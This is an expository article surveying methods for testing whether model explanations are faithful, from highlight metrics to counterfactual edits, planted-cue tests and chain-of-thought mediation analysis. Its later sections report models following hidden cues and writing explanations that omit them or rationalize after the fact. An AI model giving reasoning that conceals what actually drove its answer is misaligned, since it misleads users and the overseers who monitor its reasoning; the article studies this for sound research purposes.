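# Testing whether explanations are faithful by editing the input, and the limits of these tests in recommendation and text generation

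## What is a faithful explanation, and why test it by editing the input?

In machine learning, a faithful explanation is one that accurately describes what caused a model's output. The model takes an input, such as a loan application or a film review, and returns an output, such as a decision or a label. The explanation is an account of why the model returned that output and not another. It may come from a separate algorithm that analyses the model, or from the model itself, since a language model can write a paragraph about its own answer. Much of the literature uses the definition in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), where faithfulness is how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

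Faithful explanations can be a legal requirement. A creditor in the United States that turns down a loan application must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. Lenders now use opaque models, and explanation algorithms are one proposed way to produce the list. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read both the regulation and the purposes of the legislation behind it as requiring that the listed reasons reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. An applicant who receives an inaccurate reason may well try to fix something that did not affect the decision.

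### Plausibility and factual accuracy are different properties

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, but a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude, Anthropic's own model. It traces how Claude adds 36 and 59 and finds two parallel paths, one that roughly estimates the sum and one that works out the last digit exactly. When a user asks Claude how it got 95, however, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Most readers would accept this explanation because the sum is right and the method is valid, but it is unfaithful because Claude computed the sum differently. A faithful explanation would mention the estimate and the separately computed last digit, and would probably strike most people as odd.

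Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

An explanation can also be factually accurate without being faithful. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system answers questions from documents that a search step has retrieved, and cites them. Suppose it answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that states this. The citation is correct, but the model may have produced "Berlin" from what it learned in training and attached a matching document afterwards, in which case the cited document played no part in the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024)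 use this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and call the behaviour post-rationalization. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. Faithful and unfaithful citations look identical to the reader. Some work on cited answers also uses "answer faithfulness" for whether the document supports the statement, which is factual accuracy in the terms used here.

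*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, shows the opposite case, a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. It gives the model reasoning that argues for an incorrect answer. If the model's final answer follows that reasoning, the reasoning determined the answer and is therefore faithful, even though the answer is wrong. After adjustment for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31), so a model's accuracy did not reliably predict its faithfulness on this benchmark.

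*RFEval* tests whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning, which makes sense only if the reasoning comes before the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) calls this dependence "causal" faithfulness and distinguishes it from "explanatory" faithfulness, which means that an explanation reflects how the model decided, even if the model wrote it afterwards. Tests that edit the input mostly address explanatory faithfulness.

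### There is usually no answer key

Ideally, we would judge an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model's true reasons, but these are usually unknown, as Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) note in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*.

Human raters can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparing explanations with the correct answers to the task also fails, because the model's mistakes need explaining too, and this comparison favors explanations of what the model should have done.

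A less obvious mistake is to judge faithfulness by whether explanations help people work with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to the model. It highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they rely on the model more when it is correct and perform better. The explanations help them even though none reflects how the model reached its output.

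Another option is to examine the model's internal computation, as Anthropic did with the sum. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result even for a prompt of tens of words. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor of a commercial system rarely has.

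Testers mostly edit the input and observe how the output changes. When an explanation names part of the input as the reason for the output, anyone who can query the model can check what that implies. If the model relied on that part, removing it should weaken or change the output, and keeping only that part should leave the output roughly the same. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, describe editing the input as the common way to test faithfulness, though they doubt that it reveals anything about the model's inner workings.

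When explanations score parts of the input, this method assumes that some parts matter more than others and that they contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption but do not endorse it, and it can fail. For example, if a review contains two phrases that are each enough for a positive label, deleting either one changes little, although the model may have used both.

They also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input, and a search for counterexamples will eventually rule out every method. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for faithfulness to be measured by degree instead. The standard measures do this for at least one type of explanation.

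### Explanations that mark the input

The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes highlight explanations from natural-language explanations. A highlight explanation marks parts of the input. Typically, an algorithm gives each token (a word or fragment of a word) an importance score, and the highest-scoring tokens form the highlight. A natural-language explanation is free text and may contain words that are not in the input.

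Highlights are easy to test by editing, because the explanation is itself a piece of the input. The two usual measures take their standard form from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Write *x* for the input, *r* for the highlighted part, and *p* for the probability the model gives to the label it chose on the full input. Then:

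comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's original label falls when the highlighted part of the input is removed, so a high value supports the explanation. Sufficiency, in this version, is how much the probability of that same label falls when only the highlighted part is kept, so a *low* value supports the explanation. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the label's probability rose when the highlighted part was removed, which is a bad sign for the explanation.

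The flip version looks only at whether the label changes. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, define it as follows, with *f* for the label the model returns:

flip comprehensiveness = 1 if *f*(*x* without *r*) ≠ *f*(*x*), otherwise 0

flip sufficiency = 1 if *f*(*r* alone) = *f*(*x*), otherwise 0

They average the scores over highlights of different sizes and over all inputs. High values are good for both scores, so "high sufficiency" is a good result in one paper and a bad one in another.

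The probability and flip versions can give very different results. In an invented example, a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the explanation highlights the word "superb". The probability is 0.55 without that word and 0.90 with that word alone. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.40 and sufficiency 0.05, both respectable scores. But the label is still "positive" at 0.55, so flip comprehensiveness is 0 even though removing the word lowered the probability a good deal. However, the flip version needs only the label, which is all that many systems give a tester.

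Both versions need a decision about how long the highlight should be. DeYoung and colleagues proposed cutting it at the average length of the human-marked passages, or else averaging over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also scored random highlights for comparison, because the raw numbers depend heavily on the model. Their results for film reviews, with a classifier that used the language model BERT, give an idea of the scale:

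| Source of the highlight | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights are numbers inside the network that govern how much each token contributes at a given step. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the input. LIME's highlights were more comprehensive on all seven datasets, meaning that they had more effect on the output, while attention's highlights were closer to what people would have marked on five. The models date from 2019 and the figures are now of historical interest, but they show that plausibility and faithfulness can differ in measurements as well as in principle.

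Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also give conflicting results. Sun and colleagues compared highlights made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases, in twelve combinations of dataset, model and scoring technique. Single tokens were the most comprehensive in seven of the twelve, and phrase pairs were the most sufficient in seven. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders even without noise, because one measures whether the highlighted part was needed and the other whether it was enough. They argue that the choice between measures must depend on what the explanation is for. That seems right, since a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change presumably cares more about whether the stated reason was needed.

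### Why free text does not fit the formulas

Every formula above contains *r*, a part of *x* that a tester can delete or keep, but a natural-language explanation doesn't specify such a part. Atanasova and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony around him, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model's label is "neutral", and its explanation is "Not all men are tall."

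It is hard to say what *r* would be here. "Tall" occurs in the hypothesis and "men" resembles "man", but "not all" corresponds to nothing in either sentence. The explanation is a general fact about men, which a tester cannot delete because the input never contained it. Keeping only the explanation also fails, because "Not all men are tall" is a single sentence and the model takes a premise and a hypothesis.

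If a rule translated explanations into sets of input words, the score would depend on the rule as much as on the explanation. Atanasova and colleagues changed the tests instead. One test inserts words that alter the prediction and checks whether the new explanation mentions them. The other builds a new input from the stated reasons.

The formulas also require either a label that can change or a probability for one fixed label, and a recommender's output doesn't quite fit either form.

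### A recommender with five films in its history

A recommender takes as input a user's interaction history, meaning the items the user has watched, bought or rated. It gives every item in its catalogue a score that estimates how well the item suits someone with that history. It then shows the K highest-scoring items in order, called the top-K list. Many services attach a short reason to each recommendation, often "because you watched" followed by items from the history.

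A toy version makes the arithmetic easy to follow. A user has watched five films: four space films, S1, S2, S3 and S4, and one comedy. Two films compete for the top of the list, and the recommender scores them by these rules:

score of X = 0.1 + 0.2 × (number of space films in the history)

score of Y = 0.4, whatever the history contains

With four space films in the history, X scores 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and Y scores 0.4, so the recommender puts X first, with the explanation "because you watched S1 and S2". Unlike with a real system, we know how this recommender scores X. It counts all four space films equally and ignores the comedy.

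## How does the counterfactual edit test work, and what has it found?

Unlike the toy recommender's rule, the rule a neural classifier follows is unknown, so Atanasova and colleagues create a case where they know at least one thing that affected the output. They insert words into the input (a counterfactual edit) until the label changes (a flip), then look for those words in the new explanation.

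The test runs as follows:

1. Give the model the original input and record its label.
2. Insert a short run of words, *W*, somewhere in the input and run the model again, which produces a label and an explanation for the edited input.
3. If the label is the same as before, try a different insertion.
4. If the label has flipped, look for *W* in the new explanation. If the explanation mentions no word from *W*, count it as unfaithful.

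Step 3 excludes edits that don't change the label because, as Sun notes, an unchanged label provides no evidence about whether the explanation is faithful.

In the example of the man in the black suit, the test changes the hypothesis to "A tall person in a *blue* suit", and the model's label changes from "neutral" to "contradiction". This is correct, since the man's suit is black. The obvious reason is the colour, but the model's new explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue".

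This explanation is also nonsense, but it fails because it omits the inserted word. The test checks only for that word, so "A blue man is not a tall person" would have passed.

A failure means that the new explanation is unfaithful. Sun uses the same test but takes a failure to mean that the *original* explanation is unfaithful. This further inference is debatable because the original explanation, "Not all men are tall", was for an input without the word "blue", so it could not have mentioned that word.

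### Results on small models from 2023

Atanasova and colleagues tested T5-base, a language model that is very small by current standards, after training it on explanations written by people. They used three datasets. e-SNLI contains sentence pairs like the one about the suit, CoS-E contains common-sense questions with three possible answers, and ComVE contains pairs of sentences, one of which violates common sense. They compared four set-ups, which differed in whether one model produced both the label and the explanation or two models split the work, and in whether the model writing the explanation knew the label.

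The insertions came from two sources. A random baseline put a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. An editor, a second T5-base model, was trained to write insertions that suit a chosen label. Each source tried four candidates at each of four positions, for up to 16 edits per input. An input counted as a failure if at least one edit flipped the label and the explanation left out the inserted words.

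These are the results on e-SNLI for a single model that wrote its explanation without being given the label:

| Source of the edits | Inputs with a flip | Of these, explanation omits the words | Unfaithful, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 38.85% | 60.39% | 23.46% |
| Trained editor | 56.70% | 46.12% | 26.15% |
| Both together | 64.98% | 53.29% | 34.63% |

The last column is the product of the other two, so for random words it is 0.3885 × 0.6039 = 0.2346. The editor flipped far more labels than random words did, but its words also appeared in the explanations more often, so the two final figures are close. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the random words were unusual for the dataset and so less likely to appear in an explanation. The combined figure is well below the sum of the two because about 15% of inputs failed with both kinds of edit.

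The highest combined figures across the four set-ups were 37.04% for e-SNLI, 51.90% for ComVE and 59.04% for CoS-E. The single model that had its label available when it wrote the explanation did best on the combined figures for all three datasets, but no set-up was consistently the most faithful across both this test and a second one that rebuilds the input from the explanation.

Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading 59.04% as the share of the model's explanations that are unfaithful. The figure could be too low because inputs whose predictions never flipped are counted as if nothing were wrong with them. In the e-SNLI example, these make up 35% of the inputs, and the test provides no evidence about their explanations. The figure could also be too high as a guide to the typical explanation, because it allows up to 32 attempts per input, 16 from each source, and counts the input as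 a failure if any attempt fails. More attempts would probably find more failures, and a different editor would give a different number. A model with a perfect score could still write unfaithful explanations, because the test covers only the reasons that the tester happened to insert.

### What a missing word shows

An explanation that omits the word that flipped the label may still be faithful. Atanasova and colleagues themselves note that the inserted word may shift the model's focus to a different part of the input, which then determines the label. For example, inserting "blue" might make the model rely on "tall", in which case an explanation about tallness would describe what the model used, however badly.

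Atanasova and colleagues answer that the explanation should still point to the inserted word, because inserting it changed the label. They also expect such cases to be rare when the edit only adds words, but they left this for future work. I find their answer convincing if the reader wants to know why the label changed, but less so if the reader wants to know what the model relied on in the edited input. Explanations rarely list every factor, and they concede that an explanation that omits the inserted word may still be faithful about other factors.

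A flip may also have little to do with the content of the edit. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) controls for this in models that answer questions about images. In the test, an image editor removes one object, such as a backpack. In the control, the same editor is told to keep the content of the image as it was. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first and explained afterwards, removing an object flipped 9.4% of its answers on 500 images, and the control flipped 3.6%. When the model reasoned before answering, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. Removing the object clearly had an effect of its own, but many answers also flipped when the editor was told to change nothing.

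Inserted words may have similar side effects. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises random insertions because they often produce inputs that are irrelevant or unlike natural text. If an inserted word makes a sentence so odd that it confuses the model, the word can cause a flip without being a reason for the new prediction.

The automatic check for the inserted word can also go wrong. The definition allows an explanation to express *W* in other words, but the check looks for the words themselves, so an explanation that said "navy" for "blue" would fail. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases, which suggests that the check was adequate for their models, though it may not be for models that write more freely. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, list synonyms as a limitation of their word matching.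 They also list the opposite error, in which an explanation that calls the inserted word irrelevant still counts as mentioning it. They tried using language models to judge mentions, but early results suggested that these would introduce other errors. The image study did use a language model to judge mentions, and a manual check of 141 cases found it correct in 92.2% of them.

### An explanation that repeats the input always passes

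A more serious problem is that a model can get a perfect score simply by repeating its entire input as the explanation, as *The Probabilities Also Matter* points out. Any word the tester inserts will then appear in the explanation, so the test will never find a failure. But a reader learns nothing about which parts of the input mattered.

Siegel and colleagues prove this with a hypothetical model that picks its labels at random and repeats its input as the explanation. Whether the explanation mentions a word has no connection with whether the word affected the label, yet the model gets the best possible score on the counterfactual edit test.

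Real models can repeat an inserted word in their explanations even when it barely affects their predictions. *The Probabilities Also Matter* tested Meta's Llama 2 models on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers and long human-written explanations, which the models imitated. One question asks where you would find fish for sale. Changing "fish" to "elaborate fish" had practically no effect on the model's probabilities, but its explanation mentioned elaborate fish five times, once for each possible answer. If the added word had changed the model's answer, this explanation would have passed the test because it mentions the word.

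So an informative explanation has to mention what mattered and leave out what didn't, but the original test checks only whether it mentions what mattered.

The test also ignores the size of an effect. If a word raises a label's probability from 49% to 51%, the label may flip and the word counts as important. If a word raises it from 1% to 49%, the label stays the same and the test ignores the edit, although the model's output changed much more.

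### Correlating mentions with impact

*The Probabilities Also Matter* responds to both problems with the correlational counterfactual test, or CCT. It keeps all the edits, including those that flip nothing, and measures how much each one changed the model's probabilities. The measure is the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |*P*(label) − *Q*(label)|

*P* is the probability of a label before the edit, *Q* is its probability after the edit, and the sum runs over all labels. TVD is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if all the probability moves to labels that had none before.

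In one example, the premise describes four horses pulling a carriage, and the hypothesis is "The horses are scrawny." Llama 2 70B gives "neutral" a probability of 75.0% and "contradiction" 23.6%. When "joyous" is inserted before "horses" in the premise, "neutral" falls to 4.9% and "contradiction" rises to 94.4%, while "entailment" stays at 0.1%. The TVD is half the sum of these changes (0.701 + 0.708), or about 0.70. The new explanation, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", mentions the inserted word. Its reasoning is poor, but the explanation apparently reflects what changed the model's answer.

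Now let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. CCT is the ordinary Pearson correlation between TVD and *M* over all edits:

CCT = Σ (TVD − mean TVD)(*M* − mean *M*) / √[Σ (TVD − mean TVD)² × Σ (*M* − mean *M*)²]

Because *M* is only ever 0 or 1, the same number can be written in a way that is easier to interpret:

CCT = (mean TVD of mentioned edits − mean TVD of unmentioned edits) / (standard deviation of TVD) × √[*m*(1 − *m*)]

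where *m* is the share of edits that the explanations mention. The score is positive if the mentioned words had more effect than the unmentioned ones, and zero if there was no difference.

Suppose four edits have TVDs of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention only the words from the first two edits, CCT is 0.97. If they mention only those from the first and third, it is 0.16. If they mention all four, *M* is constant and the correlation is undefined, so repeating the input no longer gets a good score.

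The two tests can disagree badly. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Dataset | Original test: explanations that omit the word after a flip (low is good) | CCT (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best result on the original test and the worst on CCT. Its explanations mention most inserted words, whether or not they mattered. This may reflect the human-written examples in the prompt as much as the model, since the ECQA examples are long and Llama 2 copied their style. With this order of answer and explanation, the 70B model had a higher CCT than the 7B and 13B models on all three datasets.

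The 2026 image study found a similar gap with eight newer models. Its version of the original test measures the share of all cases that are not failures, and a case can fail only if the answer flips. Flips were fairly rare, so all the scores were high. On the A-OKVQA dataset, they averaged 0.951 for explanations written after the answer and 0.930 for reasoning written before it. The corresponding correlational scores were 0.303 and 0.200 on A-OKVQA, and 0.264 and 0.129 on the second dataset, SNLI-VE. Explanations written after the answer had the higher correlation for every model on both datasets, although one might expect reasoning to be more faithful if it comes first. Llama 2 was less consistent, with explanations written after the answer scoring higher on e-SNLI but lower on ComVE.

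### Explanation length and model size

The 2025 follow-up by Siegel and colleagues covers 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 edits for each of e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. It introduces phi-CCT, a simpler version of CCT that replaces TVD with whether the label flipped, and correlates this with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Phi-CCT needs only the model's text, so it can be used with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

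Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT across the experiments, while the original test accounted for only 9%. The important change was therefore to include the edits that had no effect. The complaint about 49% and 51% matters little in practice, at least with random insertions, because they seldom cause medium-sized shifts.

Correlation has a weakness of its own, however: it depends on how often the edits flip the label. Let *h* be the share of label-flipping words that the explanations mention, and *a* the share of other inserted words that they mention. The original test measures *h* alone. If *k* is the number of edits that flip the label divided by the number that don't, then:

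phi-CCT = √*k* × (*h* − *a*) / √[(*kh* + *a*)(*k*(1 − *h*) + 1 − *a*)]

A hypothetical example shows how the flip rate affects the score. One model writes short explanations, with *h* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.05, and another writes long ones, with *h* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.3. If half of all edits flip the label, the long explanations score higher, at 0.50 versus 0.42. If only 1.4% do, which was the actual rate for Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, the short explanations score higher, at 0.18 versus 0.13. The ranking reverses even though neither model has changed how it explains itself. When flips are rare, most inserted words are unimportant, and mentioning them lowers the score sharply.

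Siegel and colleagues saw this with Qwen 2.5 72B, which got higher correlations when they asked it for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones. To solve this, they give a model five length instructions, which range from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and include one that leaves length open, and plot *h* against *a* for each. The score, F-AUROC, is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It ranges from 0.5, where mentions carry no information, to 1, and doesn't depend on how common flips are.

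By this measure, larger models were more faithful than smaller ones within each family. Scores on all the tests also rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC was the most closely related to it. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so it doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

Siegel and colleagues also discuss a less encouraging reading of the trend. These are common-sense tasks, and a competent model may well solve them in roughly the way a person would describe. A model trained to write plausible explanations would then look faithful without reporting anything about its own decision process. This apparent faithfulness would not carry over to cases where people would object to the model's real reasons, which are the cases where a faithful explanation matters most.

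### How strong was the edit?

The tests above measure what an edit did to the output. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, also ask what it *should* have done. They rate each edit from 0 to 3:

- **0:** the meaning stays the same, or the change is too small to interfere with the reasoning.
- **1:** a small shift in meaning might interfere with the reasoning, but not enough to remove or reverse the support for an answer.
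- **2:** the edit weakens, removes or reverses the support for an answer without clearly favouring another one on the list.
- **3:** the edit clearly shifts support from one listed answer to another.

"Blue" in the suit example would presumably rate a 3, because it makes "contradiction" the correct label.

A helper model, Gemini 3 Flash, does the rating. It sees the question, the tested model's reasoning for it, and the edited question. On 96 edited questions, its ratings had a correlation of 0.885 with those of a human annotator. A standard measure of how far apart two texts are in meaning had a correlation of −0.096 with the human ratings. A large change in meaning can be irrelevant to the question, which helps explain this result. Gemini is less reliable in the middle of the scale and sometimes rates a 2 as a 3.

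Le and colleagues then calculate a separate flip rate for each strength *s*:

FR(*s*) = edits of strength *s* that change the answer / all edits of strength *s*

A model should have a high FR(3) and a low FR(0), so they use FR(3) − FR(0) as an overall score. They tested four small models, all several generations old by now, on 230 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. The scores for edits to the question, in percentage points, were:

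| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6 | 37.8 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.9 | 47.7 | 41.0 | 57.8 |
| Phi-3 mini | 63.3 | 59.1 | 43.5 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.5 | 53.0 | 60.9 | 42.3 |

Nearly all the models usually changed their answer after a strong edit. But they also changed it after edits that didn't justify a change, and FR(0) was often above 20%. Together with the control in the image study, this suggests that a flip may not always reflect the content of the edit.

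The scores also depend on what the tester edits. Llama 3.2 3B scored 96.0 on Sports when the edits were made to its written reasoning, compared with 12.6 when they were made to the question. Le and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised some of the questions in training and so kept giving its old answers when the questions changed. They advise comparing models only under the same type of edit.

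Their method uses the model's explanation only in the strength rating, which depends on the reasoning the model gave for the original question. Because the method doesn't check what the model says after the edit, it can't replace the search for a missing word, but it could help to interpret one. A model that doesn't mention "blue" in its explanation has left out a reason that any reader would recognise.

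Keeping only the strong edits would be a mistake, though, because edits that seem irrelevant can also change the answer. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, a man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the label "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When they changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, with the explanation that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The building's colour is irrelevant to the question, so the edit would presumably rate a 0, and nobody could have guessed from the explanation that it had changed the answer.

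## Where do the edited inputs come from, and how much does the result depend on them?

"Greyish" came from a random draw of adjectives, and few people would have chosen it on purpose. Random words are cheap, but most of them change nothing, so testers have looked for better sources of edits. There are four main alternatives to random words:

| Source of the edit | What it needs | What it can find | How it tends to fail |
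|---|---|---|---|
| An editor trained on the task | A fixed set of labels and training data | Words that push the model towards a chosen label | It proposes wording that is typical of the dataset |
| A planted cue | A hint that points to one answer | Whether the explanation mentions that hint | It covers no other influence |
| A helper model that edits whole concepts | A capable second model and an input made of separable facts | Which facts in the input affected the answer | The helper changes the wrong thing, or too much |
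| The tested model itself | Nothing else | Whether the model can predict its own behaviour | Writing skill affects the score |

### An editor trained on the task

Atanasova and colleagues based their editor on MiCE, a 2021 method by Ross and colleagues that edits a text until a classifier returns a chosen label. Ross and colleagues offered the edits themselves as explanations of the classifier, but Atanasova and colleagues used them to check explanations that the model had written.

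The editor is trained to restore one to three consecutive tokens hidden from a text, given the remaining text and the label that the tested model gave to the full text. For example, if a premise mentions a green coat, the hypothesis is "A woman in a red coat", and the model's label is "contradiction", the editor learns to fill the blank before "coat" with "red". Over thousands of examples, it learns which words go with which label. At test time, the tester inserts a blank in a new text and supplies a different label from the one the model gave. With "contradiction" as the target and a blank before "suit", the editor might write "blue".

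*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) objects that many editors learn from human annotations and use the classifier only to filter the results. Such edits reflect what people think should change the label. Training an editor on the tested model's own labels answers part of this objection, but then each new model and dataset needs a new editor.

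The editor is trained to restore the original words. Label flips matter only after training, when the tester picks the best version of the editor and discards edits that didn't work. The editor therefore favours words that already appear in the dataset with the target label, which probably explains why it flipped more labels than random words did. It would be unlikely to propose "greyish" to turn "neutral" into "entailment".

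The method also needs a target label before it can start. Natural language inference has only two alternatives to the current label, but when the output is a paragraph of free text, there is no set list of alternatives.

### Planted cues

A tester can plant a cue without an editor by adding a hint that points to one answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". The tester then runs the model with and without the hint. If the answer changes to A, the tester knows that the hint was at least one influence and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

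Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One of their cues was a set of worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often followed such cues without mentioning them in their explanations.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran planted-cue tests on models trained to reason at length before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Their score looks only at questions where the model chose a different answer without the cue and the cued answer with it:

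mention rate = (1/α) × (such questions where the explanation gives the cue as a reason / all such questions), capped at 1

The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and corrects for answers that would have changed by chance. If 20% of the explanations mention the cue and α is 0.8, the rate is 25%.

Both models are old, but small models from newer families don't do better. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reports 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.0% for Gemma 4 12B with cues such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options."

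They also told the models to ignore the user's opinion. The mention rates fell to 1.9% and 0%, but the correlation between how much each part of the prompt mattered and how often the explanations cited it as a reason rose from 0.274 to 0.475 for Qwen and from 0.335 to 0.574 for Gemma. The mention rate covers only the questions on which the model still followed the cue. A model told to ignore cues presumably follows fewer of them, so less influence is hidden overall, even if the model never mentions the cues it still follows.

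### Does leaving out the cue make an explanation unfaithful?

Low mention rates are one argument for distrusting chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper first circulated in 2025, that chain-of-thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that omits the cue may be incomplete but still faithful, because a short text can't include everything that happened in a large network.

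The tests used three cues, which were the professor's opinion, metadata that contains the answer, and black squares next to the suggested option. With three small models and three datasets, at least 80% of the explanations failed in every combination, and nearly all failed when the cue was metadata or black squares.

They then sampled 128 responses to each question and asked how likely it is that at least one of *k* explanations mentions the cue. If *n* responses give the cued answer and *c* of these mention the cue, then:

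faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*, and the score is an average over questions. When the cue was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the cue was metadata or black squares, the score barely rose for any model as *k* increased. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since more attempts wouldn't help if the model were unable to report the cue.

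This argument is weaker than it looks. They treat the steady rise as evidence against occasional, random faithfulness, but the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts rises with *k* even if faithfulness is occasional and random. A model that mentions the cue in only 13% of its responses would also reach about 0.9 after 16 attempts, although a user who reads one explanation would usually not learn of the cue. The difference between cues is more informative, because it suggests that these models can mention a person's opinion but hardly ever mention metadata. A tester who used only one of the two cues would therefore reach a very different view of the same model depending on which one it was.

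The language model that judged the mentions is another problem. It agreed with human annotations 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. If these figures all come from the same annotations, only about 16% of the explanations mentioned the cue, so a judge that always answered "no mention" would have agreed 84% of the time. In that case, the model also wrongly found a mention in about 11% of the explanations without one. These false alarms alone would produce a score of about 0.83 over 16 independent attempts. They must have been much rarer for metadata and black squares, where the scores stayed low, but they could account for much of Gemma's result.

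A better argument for their view comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the cue's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Let *p*(question, reasoning) be the probability of the cued answer. Then:

direct effect = *p*(cued question, original reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(original question, reasoning written under the cue) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

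In an invented example, the probability of the cued answer starts at 0.10. If the tester adds the cue but keeps the old reasoning, it rises to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. If the tester instead leaves the cue out but pastes in the reasoning the model wrote with the cue present, it rises from 0.10 to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. The cue is absent in the second case, so the new reasoning must have caused the increase.

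When the cue was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect for metadata, and usually smaller for black squares. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect with the metadata cue was negative, so the reasoning made the cued answer less likely.

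So reasoning that omits the cue can still help determine the answer, which makes it faithful in the "causal" sense from *The Probabilities Also Matter*, but it may fail in the "explanatory" sense. Someone who reads an argument for option B can't tell that a professor's remark prompted it, and an auditor looking for undisclosed influences needs to know that. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing cue doesn't prove unfaithfulness, and Barez and colleagues want to keep using chain-of-thought for communication and monitoring, with further checks.

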